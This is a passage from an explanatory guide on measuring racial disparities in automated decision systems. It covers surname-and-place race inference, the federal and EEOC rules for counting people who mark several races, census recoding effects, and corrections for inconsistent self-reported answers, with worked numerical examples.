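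Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their race. They inferred race from location alone because the public data contained no names. Assigning a race overstated the disparities for Black and Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Raising the probability required before assigning a race from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and raised the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

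The distortion can be large. *STRATA* cites research on small-business lending in which errors in inferred race biased the measured approval gaps by up to 43%. Imana and colleagues describe a study of Uber users in which inferred labels led to over- or underestimates of racial disparities but could still help identify which group was worse off. Inferred labels are therefore better for deciding where to investigate than for reporting an exact impact ratio.

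### Checking the inference in tax audits

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The IRS does not ask taxpayers about race, so the researchers had to infer it for about 148 million tax returns from 2014. They used taxpayers' first names, surnames and the small areas of 600 to 3,000 people where they lived.

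They calculated the disparity in two ways. The first was the weighted method. For the second, they fitted a straight line relating each taxpayer's chance of a tax audit to the probability b that the taxpayer is Black, and used its slope. If D is the true disparity, Y is 1 for a return that the IRS audited and 0 for any other, and B is 1 for a Black taxpayer and 0 for anyone else, then in a very large sample

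weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

slope estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The covariance in the first formula is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same b. The covariance in the second is positive if the IRS audits taxpayers with a high b more often than others of the same race, for example because they live in poorer areas. When both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the slope is too high, so the true value lies between them.

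Suppose the lender who favours group A keeps the same approval rates, but the rich neighbourhood is 90% A and the poor one is 10% A. Approvals are then 78% in the rich area and 22% in the poor one. The weighted gap is 45 points and the slope is 56 / 0.8, or 70 points, so the true gap of 52 points lies between them. But with the lender who favours group B, the two estimates are 18 and 115 points, and the true gap of 10 points lies below both. An auditor who doesn't know which case applies cannot treat the two estimates as limits on the true gap.

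To find out, the researchers needed taxpayers whose race they knew, so Treasury staff matched about 2.5 million tax records to North Carolina's voter file, which contains self-reported race. Both covariances were positive. The inferred probabilities also tracked the voters' own answers fairly closely, although they may have been too low for people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. Elzayn and colleagues used the known labels to correct this.

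They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Even the low end of that range is a serious disparity. Limits calculated without assumptions about the covariances, like those in the example with 1,000 applicants, could not show which group the IRS audited more.

The IRS did not use race to choose whom to audit. Much of the racial disparity in audit rates came from a decision to look for people who overclaimed benefits such as the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) instead of those who underpaid the most tax in total. In simulations, choosing EITC claimants by total underpaid tax led to lower audit rates for Black claimants than for others.

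The check is the weakest point because it depends on registered voters in one state, and fewer than half of the records had a unique match. The researchers reweighted the matched records to resemble the national population, which corrects only for the characteristics they could observe. They also counted multiracial and Hispanic people as non-Black, so the study cannot show how the IRS treated people who are both Black and White.

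### Combining inferred labels with people's own answers

A company has an advantage over the IRS because some of its applicants have reported their race. LinkedIn, for example, combines self-reports with BISG probabilities. But people who volunteered an answer may differ from those who did not, so checking BISG against their answers may miss its errors for nonrespondents. The random follow-up sample gives a better check.

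Suppose the auditor uses BISG for the 400 people who did not answer, and all 100 people in the follow-up sample reply.

| | Selected | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People who did not answer at first | 160 | 240 |
| Group B according to BISG | 60 | 116 |
| Group B in the sample, according to BISG | 15 | 30 |
| Group B in the sample, according to their answers | 16 | 34 |
| Correction (the difference times 4) | +4 | +16 |
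| Corrected number in group B | 64 | 132 |

The correction lowers the impact ratio from 0.83 to 0.79, below the four-fifths threshold, because BISG had missed members of group B mainly among the people the system rejected. Statisticians call this kind of correction a difference estimator. It has a smaller margin of error than the follow-up sample alone if BISG predicts race well, and it removes the bias on average even if BISG predicts badly.

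An auditor may also want to compare error rates, such as the share of each group's well-qualified applicants that the system rejected. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) extends the tax study's upper and lower bounds to these measures, under similar conditions on the covariances.

Another recent method, BIRDiE, assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place, rather than that neighbours with the same surname are treated alike. *ℓBISG* (2026) uses this approach to estimate disparities from inferred probabilities. BIRDiE's assumption is plausible for a credit model that doesn't use names. It fails for a résumé screener that penalises Black-sounding names, since two Black applicants from the same street would then have different chances depending on their surnames.

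A company that promised not to guess the race of people who decline to answer would break that promise by calculating the probability that they belong to each group. If it plans to use BISG, it should say so in the notice, in wording such as "If you do not answer, we may use surnames and postcodes to estimate totals for each group, but we will not record a race for you." The company should still exclude anyone who ticked "I prefer not to answer" from the calculation.

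### Why New York's audits exclude inferred labels

The mortgage study shows why New York City is sensible to bar inferred labels from Local Law 144 audits. An auditor can make the same decisions look more or less unequal by changing the confidence threshold for BISG labels, and an employer could choose the auditor whose threshold gives the best ratio. The law also requires results by race and sex combined, which produces small groups, and inference is least reliable for some of the smallest.

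Under this rule, the audit ignores everyone without a label, which can distort the ratio just as badly. An employer can reduce the problem by asking those people again before the audit, since their answers would still be self-identification. It can also run a separate analysis with BISG for its own use. If that analysis shows a much larger disparity than the official audit, the employer should find out who is missing from the audit.

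### What happens to BISG if the 2030 census drops race

BISG's tables of race by surname and by place usually come from the decennial census. The place table typically uses counts for single blocks or for tracts, which contain many blocks, according to *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of voting in Los Angeles. If the 2030 census stops asking about race, neither table will get new census data.

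BISG would keep working at first, but its errors would grow as people moved. LinkedIn's system, described in 2026, still uses tables from the 2010 census. Suppose the evenly split neighbourhood in the BISG example changes to 3,000 White and 1,000 Black residents. The correct probability for the person with the ambiguous surname falls from 77% to 53%, but the old table still gives 77%. Neighbourhoods that change this fast often get richer or poorer as well. The errors would then be linked to who gets a loan, so they would bias the measured disparity rather than cancel out.

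The American Community Survey could replace the place table, and the tax study already used five years of its data for this purpose. However, it is a sample, so its figures for small areas are rough. In 2026 the Commerce Department also banned the Bureau, which it oversees, from using noise or swapping to protect people's privacy. *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), from CCF, a health-policy centre at Georgetown University, warns that the Bureau may therefore have to publish less detail to keep answers confidential.

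The survey would be a poor replacement for the surname table, because it reaches too few people with rare names. Voter files and mortgage applications contain both names and self-reported race, but they leave out people who do not vote or borrow. *ℓBISG* uses lists of names typical of each group instead of data on how common each name is within each race. In tests on voters in Florida and North Carolina, it performed as well as standard BISG. It still requires data on the racial make-up of each place.

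An auditor can detect outdated tables by repeating the random follow-up every year. Suppose BISG predicts 30 members of group B in the sample one year, and 34 people say they belong to it. If BISG predicts 30 again two years later but 42 people say they belong, the tables are probably getting worse and the correction matters more.

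## Turning multiple answers into groups that can be compared

When an applicant marks both Black and White, the auditor has to decide whether to count that person as Black, as White, as both, or as a member of a separate multiracial group. This choice can determine whether a system passes an audit.

Suppose a company asks 720 applicants about their race and Hispanic origin, and its screening system selects 332 of them.

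| Answer | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White only | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Black only | 100 | 36 | 36% |
| Black and White | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Hispanic and Black | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Hispanic and White | 80 | 36 | 45% |
| Hispanic, no race | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Everyone | 720 | 332 | 46% |

Applicants who marked both Black and White did as well as those who marked only White. Applicants who marked only Black did much worse, and so did the few who were both Black and Hispanic.

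### Three ways to present the answers

In its 2024 standard, the Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies to use one or more of three ways to present the data. The table above uses the most detailed one, which lists each category alone and then the most frequent combinations. Each person appears once, so the percentages add up to 100, but many of the groups are small.

Another way to present the data, "alone or in combination", counts people in every category they marked. OMB considers it useful for including everyone who might have a particular experience, such as discrimination. The 60 applicants who marked Black and White now count in both groups. The system selected 72 of the 180 people who marked Black (40%) and 266 of the 540 who marked White (49%), an impact ratio of 0.81. The White, Black and Hispanic groups add up to 880 people, although only 720 applied.

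The remaining presentation keeps people who marked a single category in that category and puts everyone else in one "Multiracial and/or Multiethnic" group. The Black rate is then 36 / 100 and the White rate 200 / 400, so the impact ratio falls to 0.72. The multiracial group has 160 members and a selection rate of 45%. That rate averages over applicants who marked both Black and White (50%), both Hispanic and White (45%), and both Hispanic and Black (30%).

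OMB warns that a single multiracial group can include more than half of all American Indians and Alaska Natives, and more than half of all Pacific Islanders, so it tells agencies to use such a group only alongside another way of presenting the data. Starr and Pao (2024), in *The Multiracial Complication*, object that a group containing both Asian-White people and part-Black people is not coherent enough for most analyses. A system that learned to penalise Black applicants would not necessarily treat the two alike.

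A combined question also leaves unclear who belongs in the multiracial group. In the Census Bureau's 2015 test, about 30% of Hispanic respondents marked a second category, but only 5.5% marked two of the traditional races. In the example, the multiracial group has 160 members if Hispanic counts like any other category and 60 if only races count.

"Alone or in combination" counts avoid this problem, and their totals depend less on how the form asks the question. Starr and Pao point out that in the 2015 test, switching to a combined question lowered the share counted this way as White only from 78.6% to 75.2%, and the Black share from 8.3% to 8.1%.

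### The civil-rights rule of 2000

Three years after the government decided to let people mark several races, OMB's *Guidance on Aggregation and Allocation of Data on Race* (2000) gave agencies a rule for counting them when enforcing civil-rights law:

- A person who marked one race stays in that race.
- A person who marked White and one minority race counts as a member of the minority race.
- If a person who marked two or more minority races complains of discrimination, the agency uses the race that the complaint is about.
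- If the agency is looking for disparate impact or a pattern of discrimination, it repeats the analysis with such people in each of their minority groups.

Each person is counted once, in a single group. To limit paperwork for schools and businesses, OMB asked them to report only the five single races, the four most common pairs of races, and any other combination that made up more than 1% of the local population. Everyone else went into a residual group.

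This rule covered race but not Hispanic origin. In the example, it counts the 60 applicants who chose both Black and White as Black, along with the 20 Black Hispanic applicants, and counts the White Hispanic applicants as White. The rates are 72 / 180 for Black applicants and 236 / 480 for White applicants, so the impact ratio is 0.81 again. The rule leaves out the 60 Hispanic applicants who gave no race.

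An auditor could extend the rule to the combined question by treating Hispanic as one of the minority categories. The White group would then contain only the 400 people who marked only White. The 20 applicants who marked both Hispanic and Black fall into two minority categories, so the auditor would run the test with them in each group. The Black impact ratio is 0.80 if they count as Black and about 0.83 if they count as Hispanic.

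The rule resembles the "one-drop rule", the old American practice of classifying anyone with any African ancestry as Black. Kenneth Prewitt, who directed the Census Bureau during the 2000 census, wrote in 2005 that this resemblance had caused only "scattered grumbling" because so few people marked several races. He expected more criticism once such people made up about 10% of the population.

Unlike the one-drop rule, the 2000 rule was meant to protect people who might face discrimination, and it did not affect how they could identify themselves. But it discarded part of their answer. The "alone or in combination" count also includes everyone who marked Black, and it keeps the rest of their answer.

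OMB withdrew the rule in 2024 and did not replace it in the new standard. In the same notice, OMB withdrew its *Provisional Guidance on the Implementation of the 1997 Standards for Federal Data* (2001), which had nearly 200 pages on collecting, counting and comparing race data. An auditor can still use the 2000 rule, but should not describe it as current federal guidance.

### Why Hispanic overrides race in employment reports

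Employers' reports to the EEOC follow another rule. In 1966 the form counted only four minority groups, "Negro", "Oriental", "American Indian" and "Spanish American", as the EEOC (2026) recounts in its proposal to end the reports. By the late 1970s the form covered every employee's race. The agency proposed a "Two or more races" category in 2003 and announced in 2005 that the form would include it.

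Under the EEOC's *2024 EEO-1 Component 1 Data Collection Instruction Booklet*, anyone who answers yes to the Hispanic question counts as Hispanic, whatever races they mark. "Two or more races" therefore excludes all Hispanic employees, even those who mark both Black and White. The form also counts Middle Eastern and North African people as White, so an employee who marks only "Middle Eastern or North African" and "White" on a combined question does not count as having two races.

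New York City's bias audits use the same categories. In the example, all 160 Hispanic applicants form one group, with a selection rate of 41%, and the 60 applicants who marked both Black and White form another, with a rate of 50%. The Black group shrinks to the 100 non-Hispanic applicants who marked only Black, and its impact ratio is 0.72.

The Office of Management and Budget notes that in most civil-rights reporting, Hispanic overrides race in this way, although the federal standard never required it. The practice fits poorly with the 2024 standard, under which agencies should apply the same counting rule to every category in a table. When Hispanic overrides race, marking a second box removes a person from the White group but not from the Hispanic one.

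### How the verdict changes

The table shows how many people each rule puts in each group and how many of them the system selected.

| Rule | White | Black | Hispanic | Multiracial | Black-to-White ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic overrides race | 200 of 400 | 36 of 100 | 66 of 160 | 30 of 60 | 0.72 |
| One multiracial or multiethnic group | 200 of 400 | 36 of 100 | 24 of 60 | 72 of 160 | 0.72 |
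| Alone or in combination | 266 of 540 | 72 of 180 | 66 of 160 | None | 0.81 |
| Civil-rights rule of 2000 | 236 of 480 | 72 of 180 | Separate question | None | 0.81 |

The system fails the four-fifths threshold under the first two rules and passes under the last two, though its decisions are the same each time. The result changes because of the 60 applicants who marked Black and White. Adding them to the Black group raises its selection rate from 36% to 41%, and then adding the 20 Black Hispanic applicants lowers it to 40%.

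Both ratios are valid, but they describe different groups. The ratio of 0.72 is for people who identify only as Black, and 0.81 is for everyone who identifies as Black, alone or with another group. If the system responds to something more common among people who mark only Black, such as living in a mostly Black neighbourhood, the ratio for the larger group will hide part of the disparity. If it responds to any sign that a person is Black, leaving out people who also marked White or Hispanic would discard evidence.

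A significance test is less sensitive to the choice of grouping here. Under the employment categories, a gap as wide as the one between Black and White applicants would arise by chance about 1% of the time if the system treated the groups alike. With the 2000 rule's larger groups, the figure is about 4%. Both are below the usual 5% limit, so an auditor who used the test as well as the ratio would investigate the system under either grouping.

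### Testing groups that overlap

The standard test for comparing two selection rates assumes that nobody belongs to both groups. Counting people "alone or in combination" breaks this assumption, because the 60 applicants who identified as both Black and White are counted in both groups. If the system happens to select an unusually large number of them, both rates rise, and the gap between the rates changes less than it would if the groups didn't overlap.

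If the groups have n₁ and n₂ members, m people belong to both, and p is the selection rate when the system treats everyone alike, the standard error of the gap is

√( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ − 2m/(n₁n₂)) )

With n₁ = 180, n₂ = 540 and m = 60, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points. An auditor who left out the last term would get 4.3 points and might miss a real disparity. Including the term here lowers the calculated probability of such a gap arising by chance from about 3% to about 2%.

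The formula corrects the margin of error, but people who belong to both groups also make the gap itself smaller. If the system had rejected all 60 applicants who were both Black and White, the Black selection rate would have fallen to 23% and the White rate from 49% to 44%, giving an impact ratio of 0.53. Without those 60 people in the White group, the ratio would have been 0.47.

Comparing everyone who marked a given minority category with the people who marked only White is simpler. The two groups never overlap, so the standard test works, and the comparison group stays the same for every minority group. In the example, the impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 for Black applicants and about 0.83 for Hispanic applicants. Comparing Black applicants with everyone else would be less informative. Their ratio would rise to 0.83, partly because the comparison group would include Hispanic applicants,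 whom the system also selected less often.

The Black and Hispanic groups still overlap, because 20 people belong to both. If these 20 happen to get poor outcomes by chance, the system will look worse for both groups, so the two results are not independent. An auditor who tests several groups can still use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. It works whether or not the groups overlap, but may be stricter than necessary.

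### What small groups can show

The lowest selection rate in the example is 30%, for the 20 applicants who are both Hispanic and Black. Their impact ratio compared with applicants who marked only White is 0.60. Because the group is so small, its underlying selection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%, which would put the impact ratio between about 0.3 and just above 1. Selecting one more of these applicants would have raised the ratio to 0.70.

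A gap this wide between 20 people and the White group would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The auditor can't conclude that the system disadvantages Black Hispanic applicants or rule it out, so the sensible response is to keep collecting data. If the numbers were the same three years in a row, the group would have 60 members, and that probability would fall to about 0.3%.

The employment categories would hide this problem because they put the 20 applicants in a Hispanic group of 160 with a selection rate of 41%. Listing every combination would create groups too small to compare. The 1% threshold in the 2000 guidance suited cities and states, but 1% of 720 applicants is about seven people.

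If a group is too small to report, the auditor can merge it with another that the system is likely to treat similarly. An auditor worried about anti-Black bias might merge people who are Black and Asian with people who are Black and American Indian, but not with people who are Asian and White. The Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to label a merged group by listing its categories instead of calling it "other". In an audit, such a label would let readers judge whether the combination makes sense.

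### How recoding changed the 2020 census

If a form has write-in lines, someone also has to decide which racial categories the written answers belong in. The Census Bureau's count of multiracial people rose by 276% between 2010 and 2020, to 10.2% of the population, and much of the increase came from how the Bureau classified written answers. The share was only 3.4% in the Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey.

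The 2020 census form added a line where people who marked White or Black could write their origins. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Improvements to the 2020 Census Race and Hispanic Origin Question Designs*, the Bureau also began recording up to 200 characters of each written answer instead of 30, and up to six origins instead of two. If the Bureau classified an origin under a race the person had not marked, it added that race.

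In Starr and Pao's examples, the Bureau counted someone who marked only White and wrote "Argentina" as White and Some Other Race, because the federal standard did not treat Latin American origins as a race. It also counted someone who marked only Black and wrote "Dominican Republic" as multiracial. The Bureau took "South African" as a sign of Black origins, so it counted a White person who wrote it as White and Black.

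Starr and Pao conclude that the "multiracial boom" was largely an illusion created by these changes. The multiracial count rose by almost 700% among people aged 65 or over and by less among younger people, but mixed families or new attitudes should have produced the greatest increase among the young. In the American Community Survey, which adopted the new method after 2019, the number of Hispanic people counted as White alone fell by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2021, while the number counted as White and Some Other Race rose roughly eightfold.

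In *The “Rise” of Multiracials?*, Ventura and Flores (2025) tested this explanation by converting the survey's 2020 and 2021 answers to the 2010 method as closely as they could. They found that the new processing had doubled the multiracial share of the population and multiplied it by seven among Hispanic people. They found no comparable jump in the Current Population Survey, another large government survey, which had barely changed its processing. Some of the growth was real, however, because people born more recently were more likely to be multiracial even after the adjustment.

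The Bureau agrees that its new methods raised the count, but considers them an improvement. It told the Associated Press, in a story Newsday carried, that the results "reveal the complex way people identify themselves". It declined to rerun the 2020 data under the 2010 rules, arguing that the comparison would be inaccurate because the 2020 form had more write-in lines and collected more answers. Starr replied that the Bureau could release the data and let researchers judge. Andrew Beveridge, a sociologist at Queens College, complained that the Bureau would not show how much of the increase its changes had caused.

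The Bureau is right that the old method lost information people had deliberately given. In its own example, someone wrote "Mexican American Indian and Portuguese and African American" in 2010, and the 30-character limit cut off the end, so the Bureau never recorded "African American". Reading the whole answer is better, but this does not justify adding a race for someone who marked only White and then named a country. The evidence on the size of the effect also favours the critics, although both research teams had to estimate it indirectly because the Bureau has not published which boxes people marked before it recoded their answers.

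When a White person wrote "South African", the recoding made that person White and Black, and the civil-rights rule of 2000 then counted them as Black. Starr and Pao call this a "double switch" and warn that it could cause legal trouble for redistricting and for the population figures that agencies compare employers with.

The new method also affected the count of Black residents in New York City. The number of non-Hispanic New Yorkers counted as Black alone fell by 84,400 between 2010 and 2020. *New York City's Burgeoning Multiracial Population* (2023), a report by the city's planning department, found a decline of 9,300 when it counted everyone who had marked Black. Part of the difference came from people who marked Black and wrote an origin such as Guyanese, which the Bureau coded as Some Other Race. The planners estimated that these cases could explain up to half of the apparent decline.

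The planners judged that most of the growth in the city's multiracial population was real, but their figures support only a narrow majority. Nearly half of the growth came from people coded as Some Other Race plus either Black or White.

A company that codes written answers this way could change the result of its audit. Suppose 30 of the 100 applicants who marked only Black wrote "Guyanese", and the system selected 6 of them. If the company's software recodes these 30 as multiracial, the Black group shrinks to 70 people, of whom the system selected 30, or 43%. The impact ratio under the employment categories rises from 0.72 to 0.86, and the system passes. If the audit instead counted people by race "alone or in combination", the 30 would stay in the Black group and the ratio would not change.

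An auditor should therefore treat the boxes a person marked as the answer and use the written details only to divide a group further, for instance to compare Guyanese applicants with other Black applicants. Coding is still useful when someone marks no box and writes only "Jamaican". The auditor should store the coded category in a separate column, along with the rule used to assign it.

### How fairness research has treated multiracial people

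AI fairness researchers have often worked with data that allow each person only one race. One of their most popular datasets, Adult, comes from a government survey done in 1994, before the federal standard let people mark several races. In a 2023 study of how the field uses racial categories, Amina Abdu, Irene Pasquetto and Abigail Jacobs examined 60 papers from a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. They found that few papers explained their choice of categories and even fewer justified it.

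When the data include multiracial people, one easy solution is to leave them out. Starr and Pao note that many social scientists did this after 2000, when the group was only 2% or 3% of the population. In the example, leaving out the 60 applicants who chose both Black and White would remove 8% of the pool and give an impact ratio of 0.72.

Another solution is to count multiracial people in the comparison group, as the study of tax audits did. If the company compared the 100 applicants who marked only Black with the other 620, of whom the system selected 296, the impact ratio would be 0.75. With this grouping, a system that penalised part-Black applicants would look fairer, because penalising them would lower the comparison group's selection rate.

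In the theoretical paper *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), Michael Kearns and colleagues showed that a system can treat each race and each sex equally on average while treating people of a particular race and sex badly. They developed a method that searches a very large collection of overlapping groups for such cases. The method could handle people of several races without assigning each person to one group.

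The method multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. This keeps it from flagging gaps that affect only a handful of people, but it can also make it overlook small groups. In the example, the system selected Black Hispanic applicants 16 percentage points less often than applicants overall, and people who marked only Black 10 points less often. After the multiplication, the gap for Black Hispanic applicants counts only about a third as much as the gap for people who marked only Black, because there are so few Black Hispanic applicants.

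### Fixing the rule before seeing the results

The Black-to-White impact ratio in the example ranges from 0.72 to 0.83, depending on the grouping rule. A company can hide a disparity by trying every rule and publishing the highest ratio, while an auditor who does the same but reports the lowest will raise too many false alarms. Either could justify the choice afterwards, because each rule is reasonable for some purpose.

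The auditor should therefore write down the rule before anyone compares the decisions by race. The plan should state

- which answers put a person in each group, and which group is the comparison;
- how to code written answers;
- how small a group can be before the auditor merges it or leaves it out, and what to merge it with;
- which ratio and which significance test will count as a warning.

The auditor can look at how many people marked each combination while writing the plan, as long as the system's decisions stay hidden. The auditor can then avoid groups that are too small without knowing which grouping would favour the company.

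Sometimes the law determines the groups. An audit for New York City must use the employment categories, even if the auditor thinks they hide something. In other audits, a good main analysis compares everyone who marked a minority category with people who marked only White. The auditor can then report people who marked a single category, and the larger combinations, as planned secondary results. Publishing several results is fine if the auditor identifies the main one in the plan. The 2000 guidance also called for agencies to run some analyses more than once.

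In the example, the main analysis gives Black applicants an impact ratio of exactly 0.80, and one more rejection would have put it below the threshold. The secondary results would show a ratio of 0.72 for applicants who marked only Black. A company that reads both results would investigate why the system selects those applicants less often, whether or not the system passed.

If the company later has a good reason to change the rule, it should recalculate the earlier years, or a change in counting could look like a change in the system. It can do this only if it still has a record of the boxes each person marked, or at least a table of decisions for every combination of boxes.

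## Measuring and correcting for inconsistent and changing answers

With a record of the boxes each person marked, an auditor can recount the groups under another rule. But someone who marks Black and White this year may mark only Black next year, and the auditor can't tell from the record which answer to use.

### What makes an answer accurate

Under self-identification, only the applicant can say whether a race label is right, so an auditor can't check it against a document the way they could check age against a birth certificate. The auditor can only check whether the person gives the same answer again. People might give a different answer for several reasons.

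- **A slip.** The person ticks the wrong box or misreads the question.
- **Context.** The setting brings one part of a person's background to mind. In a survey from the mid-1990s, 12% of American adolescents reported a different race at home than at school.
- **Strategy.** An applicant who expects discrimination may mark White, and one who thinks the company wants a more diverse staff may mark a minority group.
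- **A change of identity.** Someone learns about a grandparent, joins a new community or, after immigrating, comes to accept the categories Americans use.

An audit can reasonably count an answer as correct if it is what the person would say, on reflection, to this question at the time of the decision. By this standard, slips and strategic answers are incorrect, but the adolescent who answers differently at school is correct both times because the setting is different.

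Asking a third time can help distinguish slips, context effects and changes of identity. A slip usually disappears when the person answers again, a context effect returns when the person is asked in the same setting, and a change of identity lasts. Strategic answers are the hardest to detect, because someone with a reason to hide their race will hide it every time. The best defence is to keep the labels from whoever makes the decision and to tell applicants this.

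Consistent answers can still describe people poorly. For example, an Iranian applicant whose form has no Middle Eastern or North African box may mark White every time without feeling that White fits.

### Asking again within months

After each census, the Census Bureau asks a sample of households the same questions again. The bureau's *2010 Census Content Reinterview Survey Evaluation Report* describes telephone reinterviews in June and July 2010, in which about 71% of the households called took part. In the states, 6.0% of people had a different race recorded in the reinterview than on their census form, compared with 1.0% for sex. In Puerto Rico, 22.2% had a different race recorded.

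*America's Churning Races* (Liebler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2014) reports equivalent figures for race of 4% in 1990 and 8% in 2000. Fewer respondents changed their answer to the question on Hispanic origin, at 2%, 3% and 1% in the three censuses. These numbers do not form a trend, because the race question and the reinterview methods changed between censuses.

Overall agreement can also be high when a small group's answers are very unstable. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people mark American Indian the first time, and 10 different people mark it the second time. The answers about whether a person is American Indian match for 98% of people, even though nobody marked it both times. Statisticians therefore use an index of inconsistency, which is the number of disagreements divided by the number expected by chance, multiplied by 100. In the 2000 reinterview, the index for race was about 13 for non-Hispanic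 people and 87 for Hispanic people, whose answers agreed little better than chance.

*Census Quality Survey to Evaluate Responses to the Census 2000 Question* (Bentley, Mattingly and colleagues, 2003) describes a larger study that followed in 2001. It sampled about 55,000 addresses, split into two panels. Each household answered the race question twice, once told to mark one or more races and once told to mark only one. The Bureau then matched 86% of the people to their answers in the 2000 census.

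The table shows how many non-Hispanic people gave the same answer in the survey as in the census when both let them mark several races. Panel A answered this version mainly by mail or in person, and panel B mainly by telephone.

| Answer in the 2000 census | Same answer, panel A | Same answer, panel B |
|---|---|---|
| White, Black or Asian alone | 97–98% | 97–99% |
| American Indian, Pacific Islander or Some Other Race alone | 55–58% | 72–78% |
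| Two or more races | 40% | 41% |

The figures for two or more races treat every combination as the same answer, so someone who changed from Black and White to Asian and White still counts as consistent. In panel A, more than half of the people who stopped reporting several races reported only White. An even larger number switched from one race to several, so the multiracial total changed little.

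Bentley and colleagues found similar results when they looked only at panel A households where the same person had answered both times. This suggests that the inconsistent answers did not arise mainly because a different family member filled in the form the second time.

An auditor can rely on most answers of White, Black or Asian alone. A separate multiracial group is much less reliable, because more than half of its members might be in another group if the auditor asked again a year later.

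### Change over a decade

Liebler and colleagues linked the 2000 and 2010 census answers of 162 million people and found that 9.8 million (6.1%) gave a different answer for race, Hispanic origin or both in 2010. The researchers left out people whose answers came from a neighbour or whose race the Census Bureau had filled in. The linked records also underrepresented the groups whose answers change most. The researchers estimated that the figure for everyone counted in 2000 would have been 8.3%.

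The rates differed greatly between groups. This table covers non-Hispanic people in the linked data.

| Answer | People in 2000 | Left by 2010 | Joined by 2010 | People in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 124.8 million | 2.0 million (2%) | 1.4 million | 124.2 million |
| Black | 15.5 million | 573,000 (4%) | 403,000 | 15.3 million |
| Asian | 5.6 million | 265,000 (5%) | 241,000 | 5.6 million |
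| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1,046,000 | 322,000 (31%) | 319,000 | 1,043,000 |
| Pacific Islander | 153,000 | 52,000 (34%) | 55,000 | 155,000 |
| White and Black | 417,000 | 168,000 (40%) | 249,000 | 498,000 |
| White and American Indian | 576,000 | 441,000 (77%) | 516,000 | 650,000 |

Nearly a third of the American Indian group's members left it, but almost as many people joined, so the group shrank by only 0.3%. Comparing the two totals would therefore hide most of the movement. About 158,000 people changed from American Indian to White, and 173,000 changed from White to American Indian.

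Some of these changes probably result more from the form than from changes in how people identify. The two most common were from Some Other Race to White and the reverse, among people who reported being Hispanic both times. Together they made up 37% of all changes. Nearly twice as many people moved to White as away from it, perhaps because the 2010 form had a new note that Hispanic origins are not races. The Bureau also links some records to the wrong person. Liebler and colleagues estimate that this happened in 0.2% to 1.2% of their cases, and these errors matter most for small groups.

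Broader groups are sometimes more stable. Of the people who reported being Hispanic and White in either year, 48% did so in both, compared with 87% for Hispanic people of any race. Counting everyone who marked Pacific Islander, alone or in combination, also improves stability. The same approach reduces stability for American Indians, because many who leave the group stop marking American Indian altogether.

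A later study found a similar amount of change over a shorter period. Anders, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Ethnoracial Transformations?*, linked the 2010 census answers of 22.9 million adults to their answers in the American Community Survey between 2010 and 2019, and found that 6.9% gave a different answer. About 98% of non-Hispanic White people, 93% of Black people and 86% of Asian people stayed in their group. Answers differed even when people filled in both forms in 2010, which suggests that some of the differences come from the setting or the survey rather than a lasting change of identity.

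### How wrong labels shrink a gap

When labels are wrong at random, they mix the two groups together and make the system look fairer than it is. Suppose a share *a* of the applicants labelled White would, on reflection, call themselves Black, and a share *b* of those labelled Black would call themselves White. Let p₁ be the true selection rate for White applicants and p₂ the true rate for Black applicants. If people with wrong labels have the same chance of selection as others of their true group, the auditor will measure

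White rate = (1 − a)p₁ + a·p₂

Black rate = b·p₁ + (1 − b)p₂

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured gap = (1 − a − b)(p₁ − p₂)

If the true rates are 50% and 35%, with a = 0.02 and b = 0.20, the measured rates are 49.7% and 38%. The measured gap is 11.7 percentage points instead of 15, or 78% of its true size, and the measured impact ratio is 0.76 instead of 0.70.

These error rates are much too high for most comparisons of Black and White applicants. The tables in Bentley and colleagues give a rough estimate of realistic rates if we treat the census answer as the truth and the later survey answer as the label. Among people who reported White or Black alone both times, about 1.3% of those labelled Black in panel A had reported White in the census, and about 0.1% of those labelled White had reported Black. At these rates, a true gap of 15 points would be measured as 14.8.

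In the same comparison, by contrast, 34% of the people labelled American Indian in panel A had been recorded as White in the census, as had 14% in panel B. If the true impact ratio for American Indian applicants were 0.70, the auditor would measure about 0.80 with panel A's figure and 0.74 with panel B's. A system that clearly fails the four-fifths test could thus appear to pass it. As with boxes ticked by accident, a few wrong labels distort the results most in a small group.

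An auditor who knows *a* and *b* can reverse the calculation. Dividing the measured gap of 11.7 points by 0.78 gives the true gap of 15 points, and solving the two equations for p₁ and p₂ recovers the true rates of 50% and 35%. The margin of error grows in the same proportion as the gap, so the auditor needs about 1.6 times as many applicants to get evidence as strong as error-free answers would provide. Deliberately scrambling answers similarly increases the number of applicants needed, but the auditor knows the error rate because they set it.

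Research on training fair models uses the same formula. In *Noise-tolerant Fair Classification* (2019), Alexandre Lamy and colleagues showed that a developer with noisy labels can keep an existing training method and permit a smaller gap. With the error rates above, a developer who wants a true gap of at most 5 points should allow a measured gap of at most 3.9 points.

Serena Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, make weaker assumptions about the errors. Their method trains the model to satisfy the fairness requirement for every set of true groups that is close enough to the recorded ones. This gives more protection when nobody knows which labels are wrong, but it can make the model less accurate. The developer still has to know roughly how many labels are wrong.

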